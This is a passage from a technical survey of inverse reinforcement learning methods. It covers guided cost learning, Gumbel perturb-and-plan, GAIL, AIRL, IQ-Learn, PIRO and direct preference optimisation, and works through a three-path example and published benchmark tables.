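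Some path integral methods leave out the division by q. In the three-path example, a sampler that draws C eight times and A and B once each would give C a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.67. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, treat the sampled paths as a list of candidates and, in each round, add the path that is optimal under the current cost function. If the list contained only A and B, the first addition would be C, and the sum would be exact. On a real robot the list never becomes complete, but the optimiser at least finds the low-cost paths, which contribute most to the sum.

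### Guided cost learning

The best sampler draws each path with its maximum entropy probability. Every weight exp(−cost)/q, where q is the sampler's probability of drawing the path, would then equal Z, so a single sample would give Z exactly. But those probabilities are what the learner has to compute, and they change whenever the cost function does.

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) gradually approaches this ideal by training the sampler, which is a controller for the robot, alongside a neural network cost function.

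1. Start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller on the robot and record the paths.
3. Add them to the paths from all earlier rounds.
4. Update the cost function with the importance-weighted gradient.
5. Fit a simple linear model of the dynamics to the new paths, and use it to improve the controller under the updated cost function. Limit how far the controller may change.
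6. Return to step 2. At the end, keep both the cost function and the controller.

The controller therefore takes one small step towards the optimum in each round, where older methods solved the whole planning problem.

The stored paths come from many controllers, so the learner replaces q with the average of their densities. This prevents a path that its own controller rarely produces from getting a huge weight, as long as another controller would produce it often. In step 5, the controller must minimise expected cost minus entropy, because minimising expected cost alone would concentrate it on one path and make it a poor sampler.

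Finn and colleagues tested these details by generating 40 demonstrations of a moving point from known distributions and trying to recover those distributions. The full method came closest. Without the importance weights, it found roughly the right average path but far too much variation around it. Without the entropy term, the paths did not vary at all.

To prevent a failure that they say happened frequently, a learner that estimates Z from small batches must also include the demonstrations among its samples. Suppose a batch in the three-path example contains B and C but not the demonstration, A. The learner can then make A seem ever more probable by raising the cost of grass. With weights of (10, 0.1), A costs 0.5 and the other two paths cost 20.2 and 30. The estimated log Z is −19.8 and the objective is 0.5 − 19.8 = −19.3, although its true value is almost exactly zero. Once A is in the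 batch, lowering A's cost also raises the estimate of Z, so the objective can no longer fall without limit. An objective that keeps falling is therefore a sign of this failure. In a problem with a finite list of paths, any negative value proves that the estimate is wrong, because no probability exceeds 1.

### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, which used one arm to put a plate into a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. People gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding the arm by hand. For pouring, the robot had to locate the target cup with its camera. With a cost function that the researchers had written themselves for the plate task, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

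The comparison method was relative entropy learning, which had done better than the path integral method in simulation. It used the same neural network but a fixed sampler. In the plate task, success meant putting the plate in the right slot without breaking it. In the pouring task, the score was the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task | Relative entropy | Guided cost learning, its own controller | Guided cost learning, new controller |
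|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network cost | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network cost | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler cost | 0% | 0% | – |

The "new controller" column shows the results of training another controller from scratch on the learned cost function. The simpler cost function was quadratic in the robot's measurements.

For the plate task, the guided method needed 90 robot runs of 5 seconds each, or seven and a half minutes of motion. The relative entropy method had 100 runs, and more would probably not have made it succeed. In simulation, extra samples generally did not help methods with fixed samplers, because the samples all came from the same unsuitable distribution.

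For reward learning, the last column matters most. The pouring controller worked, but a new controller based on the same cost function delivered only about a third of the almonds. Finn and colleagues write that for complex skills, the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost function. That is a reasonable way to teach a robot to pour, but it doesn't produce a reward that another planner can use in a new place, which was the original reason for inferring rewards. The plate task did produce a reusable cost function, at least for other slots in the same rack.

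The network also needed regularization to avoid overfitting. One penalty discouraged sudden changes in cost from one moment to the next, and another encouraged the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration. Without the first, a simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. The second suits tasks that end in a particular state but would make little sense for a patrol route.

### Replacing the sample or the logarithm

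In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) generate sample paths for driving tasks with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a path towards lower cost and adds random noise. They also consider a version that needs less computation because it replaces sampling with optimisation, since many control problems have fast optimisers. In this version, the learner compares the demonstration with one optimised path. This is the margin update without the loss, so learning stops as soon as the demonstration is optimal, however small the margin.

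Another recent variant removes the logarithm. The estimated log Z is the logarithm of an average over all samples, so a learner cannot split it into separate terms and process them as data arrive. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want to infer an opponent's aims during an encounter, when waiting for a complete batch is not an option. They assume that costs and sampling densities stay within fixed limits. The logarithm of an average can then exceed the average of the logarithms by at most a constant, which leads to an upper bound on the guided cost learning objective:

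average cost of the demonstrations − average cost of the sampled paths + a constant

This is a sum, so each new observation adds a term. The learner updates the network with a second-order method similar to the extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. The sampler is a controller that tries many random variations of its current plan and favours the ones that score better. Ghanem and colleagues report better results than several leading methods on simulated benchmarks.

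The bound is looser when the weights span a wider range. In the three-path example with a uniform sampler, the largest weight is e² times the smallest, and the constant can be as low as 0.47. If the logarithms of the weights could differ by 100, the constant would have to be about 94, and the bound would barely constrain the likelihood. The new objective also omits the importance weights, so its gradient matches that of the true likelihood only if the sampler already follows the current cost function closely.

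### Adding noise and calling a planner

Unlike sampling methods, perturb-and-plan methods use the planner that makes margin learning attractive. Papandreou and Yuille (2011), in *Perturb-and-MAP Random Fields*, add random noise to the local terms of a cost function and then minimise the altered function. Each run of the optimiser yields one random sample.

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that often arises as the distribution of the largest of many random quantities. A program can draw it with the formula −ln(−ln U) − 0.577, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and the constant makes the average zero. If every path gets its own independent draw, and the learner subtracts this from the path's cost, two exact results follow:

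- The path with the lowest altered cost is A, B or C with exactly the maximum entropy probabilities.
- The average of the lowest altered cost is exactly −log Z.

For example, draws of 2.6, 0.3 and −0.2 change the costs of A, B and C from 5, 4 and 3 to 2.4, 3.7 and 3.2, so A goes from the highest cost to the lowest. A ends up with the lowest cost in 9% of draws.

The second result takes one line to prove. The chance that a Gumbel draw is at most t is exp(−exp(−(t + 0.577))). For every altered cost to be at least −t, each path's draw must be at most t plus the path's cost. Multiplying these chances adds up the inner exponentials and gives

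exp(−exp(−(t + 0.577)) × Z)

which is the same Gumbel distribution moved by log Z. Economists have long used the first result to model how people choose among a few options.

With one draw per path, however, the learner would have to list the paths again. Hazan and Jaakkola (2012), in *On the Partition Function and Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations*, therefore study noise that takes less computation because it is attached to small parts of a solution. On a map, this means one draw per move, after which an ordinary planner can find the best path. The resulting distribution is only approximate. The table shows the probabilities for the version of the three-path example in which B and C share their first 2 metres of grass.

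| Path | One draw per path (exact) | One draw per move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0.134 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.665 | 0.633 |

B and C share the noise on their common stretch, so an unfavorable draw there makes both score worse at once, and A is chosen more often than it should be.

What remains is a bound. Hazan and Jaakkola prove that with the cheaper noise,

average of the lowest altered cost ≤ −log Z

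The bound is stated for problems in which a solution assigns a value to each of several variables, but the same argument works one junction at a time on a deterministic map without loops. In the example, the average is 2.53 and −log Z is 2.59. Adding noise to larger groups of variables can tighten the bound. Putting every variable in a single group makes it exact, but the computation then grows exponentially with the number of variables.

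### A margin method with noise in place of the loss

For learning, Hazan and Jaakkola replace −log Z with this average. In terms of paths and costs, the learner minimises

cost of the demonstration − average of [min over paths of (cost − noise)]

The hinge objective of Maximum Margin Planning has the same form, with the loss in place of the noise, and the two can share software. For the noise-based objective, the learner draws noise for each move, subtracts it from the costs, runs the planner, and repeats this perhaps ten times. The correction is the demonstrated counts minus the average counts of the returned paths. The noise-based objective is convex and, unlike the hinge, smooth. It is never less than the true negative log probability. In the example, it is 5 − 2.53 = 2.47, and the true value is 2.41.

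In their main learning experiment, Hazan and Jaakkola trained a model to clean up black-and-white pictures of a man's silhouette in which 10% of the pixels had been flipped. The model had about 20,000 parameters and ten training images. An exact sum was impossible, but an approximate optimiser could find good labellings. Training with noise gave an error of 1.8% of pixels on the test images, compared with 8.2% for a structured SVM, which uses the same kind of optimiser without noise. This is a large difference for software that already existed, but every picture showed a similar silhouette, so the test provides little evidence about varied data.

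In tests on grids of 100 two-valued variables, where neighbouring variables influence each other, the bound was tighter than a standard competing bound when individual variables were strongly biased towards one value. Ten noisy runs gave nearly the same results as 100. If the same held for routes, the inner problem would take about ten times as long as in margin learning.

In route planning, Gumbel noise can make the cost of a move negative because the noise has no upper limit. If a move costs 3, its altered cost is negative in 2.8% of draws. On the earlier map of a million cells, about 220,000 moves would have negative costs, and some would almost certainly form loops with a negative total cost. Dijkstra's algorithm may then return a wrong route without warning, whereas Bellman–Ford can detect such a loop.

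Drawing fresh noise for every time step removes the loops, since time only moves forward. But the planner must then search a separate copy of the map for each of the 2,000 steps. That is 16 billion moves in total, as many as the exact backward pass examines, so the search would be no faster than computing the exact sum. The alternative is to truncate the noise so that every cost stays positive. Ten runs of Dijkstra's algorithm would then take under 20 seconds, compared with more than 5 minutes for the two exact passes, but the bound would no longer be guaranteed.

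Perturb-and-plan is therefore more promising for matchings and cuts, where only the exact sum is hard to compute. The method depends entirely on the optimiser. *Perturb-and-max-product* (2021) attributes the slow progress of this line of research to the general difficulty of that optimisation, and replaces the exact optimiser with an approximate one that runs in parallel.

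## Updating reward and policy together instead of solving the inner problem

Guided cost learning improves its controller in small steps, but it still uses the controller's paths as weighted samples for estimating Z. A simpler method omits the weights. The learner runs a single policy in a simulator or on the robot and uses the average feature counts of the resulting paths in place of the exact expected counts. It then adjusts the cost function, improves the policy a little under the new costs, and repeats. As long as the policy adapts quickly enough to the changing costs, its behaviour stays close to what the current costs imply.

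Suppose the policy in the three-path example starts by choosing each path a third of the time, with weights of (1, 1). Its expected counts are (1.67, 2.33), so the first correction is (−1.67, 2.67) instead of the exact (−2.49, 4.06). The signs are right, but the correction is too small because the policy doesn't yet choose the lowest-cost path more often than the others.

### One objective for both families

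The starting point for these methods is the objective

cost of the demonstrations − min over policies of (expected cost − entropy)

which the learner minimises by changing the cost function. Papers that use rewards usually reverse the sign and maximise the demonstrated return minus the learner's best return. Because the inner minimum has a minus sign in front of it, the problem is a game in which the cost function and the policy pull in opposite directions:

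min over costs, max over policies: cost of the demonstrations − expected cost of the policy + entropy of the policy

On a deterministic map, the inner minimum equals −log Z. With weights of (1, 1), the maximum entropy probabilities give an expected cost of 3.42 and an entropy of 0.83, and the difference, 2.59, is −log Z. When outcomes are random, causal entropy replaces path entropy, and the soft Bellman equations give the minimum.

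Without the entropy term, the inner minimum is the expected cost of the best policy, and the objective is that of Maximum Margin Planning with the loss removed. Both families can therefore call the same reinforcement learning routine, which improves a policy by trial and error. They differ only in whether the routine adds an entropy bonus, which takes almost no extra computation because the policy already gives the probabilities of its actions.

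If both the loss and the entropy are left out, the costs can all be zero, so methods that use this form usually keep the policy and discard the costs.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the older nested methods as dual ascent, which fully solves the policy problem for one setting of the costs before changing them. They point out that this works well when the policy problem is easy to solve. It is easy for a robot with a fast path planner, but hard for a simulated humanoid that has to learn to walk by trial and error.

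### A classifier with the partition function inside

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. For equal numbers of real and generated samples, the best possible discriminator outputs p / (p + q), where p is the sample's probability in the real data and q its probability under the generator.

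Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, apply this to paths. The learner's policy is the generator, so the learner can compute q and has to model only p. They use the maximum entropy formula for it:

D(path) = [exp(−cost) / Z] / [exp(−cost) / Z + q(path)]

Here Z is simply one more number that the learner adjusts while it trains the discriminator. Finn and colleagues prove three results:

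- The value of Z that minimises the classification error is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, computed from an equal mix of demonstrations and samples.
- At that value, the gradient for the cost function is the same as in guided cost learning, provided that guided cost learning uses the current model to estimate the density of the demonstrations.
- The generator's loss is its expected cost minus its entropy, plus a constant.

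In the three-path example, a uniform policy has q = 1/3. With weights of (1, 1) and the correct Z, D is 0.21 for the demonstrated path A and 0.67 for path C. The classifier is wrong about both, and training corrects it by lowering the cost of A and raising the cost of C. The best cost function doesn't depend on the policy, because D is optimal exactly when exp(−cost) / Z equals p. Finn and colleagues suggest that this may make training more stable.

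They did not test the method. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it failed on all but the simplest of four control tasks. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, it scored −671, compared with −988 for random actions and 1,811 for the expert. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator that classifies whole paths easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal.

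### Imitation without a reward

In Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the discriminator classifies individual state-action pairs. It is an ordinary neural network that contains no cost function or partition function Z.

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Take a gradient step that improves the discriminator's estimate D of the probability that a pair came from the learner and not the expert.
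3. Treat log D as the cost of each pair and improve the policy by one step of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can change.
4. Return to step 1.

If the discriminator were always optimal, this would minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's visits to state-action pairs. This measure of distance is zero only when the two match.

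Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on a humanoid it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, stayed below 60% on the humanoid but needed less data than GAIL on a task where an arm reaches for a target. Ho and Ermon used GAIL's entropy term only on the reaching task, so on the other eight GAIL was closer to margin learning without a loss than to maximum entropy learning.

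GAIL needed about as much interaction with the simulator as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. Ho and Ermon present this as a weakness, and it would be one on a physical robot. But a nested method would need about that much interaction each time it updated the cost function.

GAIL saves computation but does not produce a reward that can train a new policy, so it is useful only to someone who wants the policy itself. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair, so log D is the same everywhere and a new policy cannot learn from it.

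### Recovering a reward that transfers

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu and colleagues, also classifies single steps but restores the special discriminator:

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(action | state)]

where π is the learner's policy and f is a learned score. The policy receives log D − log(1 − D) as its reward, which works out to f − log π, so it maximises f plus its own entropy.

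At the optimum, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. This quantity, called the advantage, is a poor reward because it depends on the map. If an expert follows the maximum entropy probabilities under weights of (1, 1), f at the gate is −2.41 for the road and −0.09 for the grass. The grass scores well only because good routes lie beyond it. If a fence later closes those routes, f is still higher for the grass.

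Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward and a shaping term:

f = g(state) + γ h(next state) − h(state)

where γ is the discount factor. Adding a shaping term of this form to a reward never changes the optimal policy, so demonstrations alone can't separate it from the reward. The restriction that g depends only on the state does separate them. In a deterministic environment where the true reward also depends only on the state, g equals the true reward and h equals the soft value function, both up to a constant.

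Without discounting, the soft value of a state is log Z(s), so AIRL still involves the partition function. The road's score of −2.41 is its reward, −5 for 5 metres, minus log Z at the gate, which is −2.59. AIRL estimates log Z(s) from experience for every state the policy visits, whereas soft value iteration computes it by sweeping over the whole map.

The theorem has two conditions that matter on maps. First, a chain must link all the states, where each neighbouring pair in the chain can be reached in one step from the same state. A grid with only four moves per cell fails, since every move takes the robot to a cell of the opposite colour, as on a chessboard, so no cell leads to both a black and a white cell in one step. Letting the robot stand still fixes this. Second, the unknown constant is harmless only if every policy runs for the same number of steps. If an episode ends when the robot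 reaches the goal, a constant added to every step penalises or rewards long routes.

In the main transfer test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy.

| What they transferred to the damaged robot | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward that depends only on the state | 130.3 |
| Whole-path discriminator's reward | about −44 |
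| GAIL policy | −58.8 |

Of the learned rewards, only AIRL's made the damaged robot move forward, and its score was less than half of what the true reward achieved. Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when nothing changes. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

AIRL suits problems in which the learner cannot compute Z and has no model of the dynamics. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites both reasons for building on AIRL to control chemical reactors using historical operating data. The learner must still run and improve a policy in every round, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) warns that AIRL may require a lot of computation.

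### Learning action values directly

Later methods shrink the inner loop further or remove it. *IQ-Learn* (Garg et al., 2021) learns only the soft Q-function. For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function, and the soft Q-function determines the best policy. The learner can therefore search over Q alone, without updating a separate reward or policy.

The reward does not come for free, though. As in ValueWalk, but with soft values, each step's cost is Q minus the expected V of the next state. Substituting this into the maximum entropy objective, without discounting and with V = 0 at the goal, makes the terms between steps cancel:

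cost of the demonstration − V(start) = sum over steps of [Q(state, action) − V(state)] = −log probability of the demonstrated actions

This is the objective of behavioural cloning. Adding 10 to both Q-values at the junction in the three-path example leaves every action probability unchanged, but lowers the implied cost of the grass before the junction by 10 and raises the costs after it by 10. The bare objective therefore has the same value for both cost functions.

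Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that IQ-Learn adds a regulariser, and the choice among cost functions depends on it. They also warn that rewards derived from Q are tied to the training environment and may transfer poorly to one with different dynamics. IQ-Learn can train on recorded data alone, but the data must then cover the states that the policy will reach.

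### One policy step per reward step

Zeng and colleagues' maximum likelihood method, ML-IRL (2022), keeps an explicit reward. It alternates between one round of soft policy iteration and one gradient step on the reward. Each round of policy iteration re-evaluates the policy and shifts it towards better actions. According to Chen and colleagues, the reward's step size is proportional to 1/N^σ for a run of N rounds, with σ between 0 and 1, so the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to follow. If each policy computation is exact, the error bound shrinks at a rate of 1/N + 1/N^σ, and for linear rewards the method reaches the global optimum. With σ = ½, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 reduces the bound about tenfold.

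Two other methods reduce the exploration that a policy needs. Swamy and colleagues' FILTER (2023) resets the learner to states from the demonstrations. Suppose a task consists of ten doors in a row, each with three handles, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. Random choices get through all ten doors about once in 59,049 attempts. A learner that starts at the last door gets through after about 3 attempts, and by working backwards it can learn the whole sequence in about 30. Resetting requires a simulator that can start from any recorded state, because a real vehicle like Crusher can't be placed halfway along a route at full speed.

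Ren and colleagues' HyPE (2024) needs no such resets. It trains the policy on a mixture of the policy's own experience and the expert's data, which reduces unnecessary exploration. The demonstrations must include the expert's actions, and they help only in the parts of the environment they cover.

### A guarantee that never lets the reward move

Chen and colleagues' own method, trust region reward optimisation, is meant to guarantee that no update makes the demonstrations less likely. After finding the optimal policy for the old reward, the learner chooses the new reward that maximises

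demonstrated return − return of the old policy − C × largest change in the reward of any state-action pair

They prove that the likelihood of the demonstrations then never falls, again assuming exact policy optimisation. However, this is only because their constant C is so large that the best new reward is always the old one, so the reward never changes. Let ε be the largest change in the reward. Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the difference between the two returns can improve by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The penalty is at least 2 × (number of actions) × ε/(1 − γ)², which is always larger. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the gain is at most 200ε and the penalty is at least 80,000ε.

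Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and leads to "excessively small reward updates". Their practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable coefficient that rises when the last change in the reward overshot a target and falls when the change was too small. It also replaces exact optimisation with a few rounds of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. Neither replacement preserves the guarantee, so the evidence for PIRO has to come from experiments.

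The table shows the scores from their tests on simulated robots with one demonstration per task, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Walker | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5,926 | 5,501 | 5,525 | 3,633 | 12,266 | – |
| GAIL | 997 | 508 | 4,158 | 3,536 | 1,299 | 3–14 |
| AIRL | 991 | 281 | 73 | 14 | 2,251 | 5–8 |
| FILTER | −376 | 292 | 78 | 37 | 0 | 9–41 |
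| HyPE | 2,801 | 718 | 1,479 | 2,594 | 6,473 | 11–70 |
| IQ-Learn | 3,590 | 1,848 | 3,023 | 3,425 | 3,826 | 7–57 |
| ML-IRL | 5,383 | 5,573 | 4,795 | 3,316 | 11,873 | 93–166 |
| PIRO | 5,967 | 5,955 | 5,644 | 3,362 | 12,587 | 96–178 |

PIRO beat ML-IRL by a modest 1% to 18%, and both did far better than the adversarial methods on most tasks. Slow updates to an explicit reward therefore seem to work well. On harder tasks, PIRO's lead was larger but its results were weaker. For example, it scored 254 at handling a pen with a robot hand, compared with 1,063 for the expert and 44 for the best alternative.

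The older methods' low scores may partly reflect the test setup. GAIL matched the expert on the humanoid in Ho and Ermon's tests but reached only 9% of the expert's score in Chen and colleagues' tests. Having a single demonstration may explain part of this gap, but Chen and colleagues also gave every method the same batch sizes and number of training steps, which may suit some better than others. Computing time still differed, since an iteration of PIRO took at least 12 times as long as one of AIRL. FILTER's near-zero scores are particularly hard to interpret without a test under the settings used in its original paper.

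### Comparing two options instead of all of them

As with Brown and Niekum's rankings, a model of pairwise comparisons has to normalise over only two options instead of all behaviours, so margin and maximum entropy learning then need the same computation. *Learning from Failures* uses either type of loss in the same algorithm for language models. Both depend only on Δ, the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other:

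margin loss = max(0, M − Δ)

maximum entropy loss = log(1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

where M is the required margin and τ controls how sharply the model distinguishes between the answers. If someone prefers A to C under weights of (1, 1), Δ is 3 − 5 = −2. With M = τ = 1, the losses are 3 and 2.13. Their gradients point in the same direction, and the second is 88% as long as the first.

A partition function can still appear if the learner wants a policy as well as a reward. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for training language models, removes it by subtraction. Suppose a policy π maximises expected reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy π₀. Its probability for an answer y to a prompt x is then π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) sums over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

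r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can compute, and the learner can train the policy by substituting this expression for Δ in the maximum entropy loss. The three-path example confirms that log Z cancels. With a uniform reference and β = 1, log(0.090/0.665) is −2, which is the reward of A minus that of C. A single demonstration has no second option to subtract, so log Z stays in the objective. Because log Z cancels in comparisons, the learner also can't use them to determine how an answer to one prompt compares with an answer to another.

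### When the policy lags or circles

In joint training, the correction to the reward is exact only if the policy is already optimal for the current reward. Fu and colleagues state this condition in their proof for AIRL, but in practice a policy updated in small steps never quite meets it.

When the policy lags behind the reward, the reward overshoots. In the three-path example, the exact correction shrinks from (−2.49, 4.06) to (−1.21, 1.93) after the first update. If the policy has not moved, the learner repeats the old correction, which is about twice the right size. After a third update like this, the weight for road is negative. To check for lag, one can freeze the reward and continue training the policy. If the policy's feature counts change substantially, it needs more steps between reward updates.

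The game can also cycle without converging. Suppose an expert uses two equally good routes half the time each, while the learner starts by taking the left one 90% of the time. The learner lowers the left route's reward, and the policy moves right. When the policy reaches an even split, the left route still has the lower reward, so the policy overshoots. Without entropy, and with steps of 0.1 for both updates, the left route's share swings between about 90% and 10% roughly every 63 rounds and never settles. An entropy term pulls the policy towards an even split and damps the swings.

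Real training is less regular, but Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the instability of adversarial methods partly to this kind of game, along with rough approximations and sensitivity to settings. Warning signs include a policy whose score repeatedly rises and falls, and a reward that keeps changing after the policy has matched the demonstrations.

### Good imitators with poor rewards

As the pouring task showed, a policy can succeed even when its learned reward is too poor to train a new policy. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether several methods have this problem by training new policies from scratch on the learned rewards. The task was to move a simulated point to the centre of a plane, given four demonstrations. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode.

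| Method | Original policy | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Guided cost learning produced the best policy but the worst reward. On new starts, the standard errors for AIRL and exact maximum entropy are larger than the figures themselves, but the exact method's result still suggests that errors in estimating Z are not the only problem. A flexible neural network can fit four demonstrations by giving high rewards near the demonstrated paths and low rewards everywhere else. Such a reward isn't wrong, but it gives no guidance to a policy that starts elsewhere. With three times as much training, a new policy on AIRL's reward did find the goal.

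BC-IRL changes the objective used to learn the reward. It updates the policy under the current reward, measures how far the new policy's actions are from the expert's, and differentiates through the policy update to find a reward that would have brought them closer. The reward therefore has to be useful wherever the policy explores. But the method needs a reinforcement learning algorithm that can be differentiated with respect to the reward, which rules out some of the more data-efficient ones.

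Szot and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to reach for targets in a small region, where BC-IRL's and AIRL's rewards both produced success rates of at least 96%. When they used these rewards to train new policies on the widest range of targets, the success rate was 76% with BC-IRL's reward and 34% with AIRL's. AIRL's original policy succeeded 38% of the time without further training, so using AIRL's reward to train a new policy had no advantage over keeping the original one.
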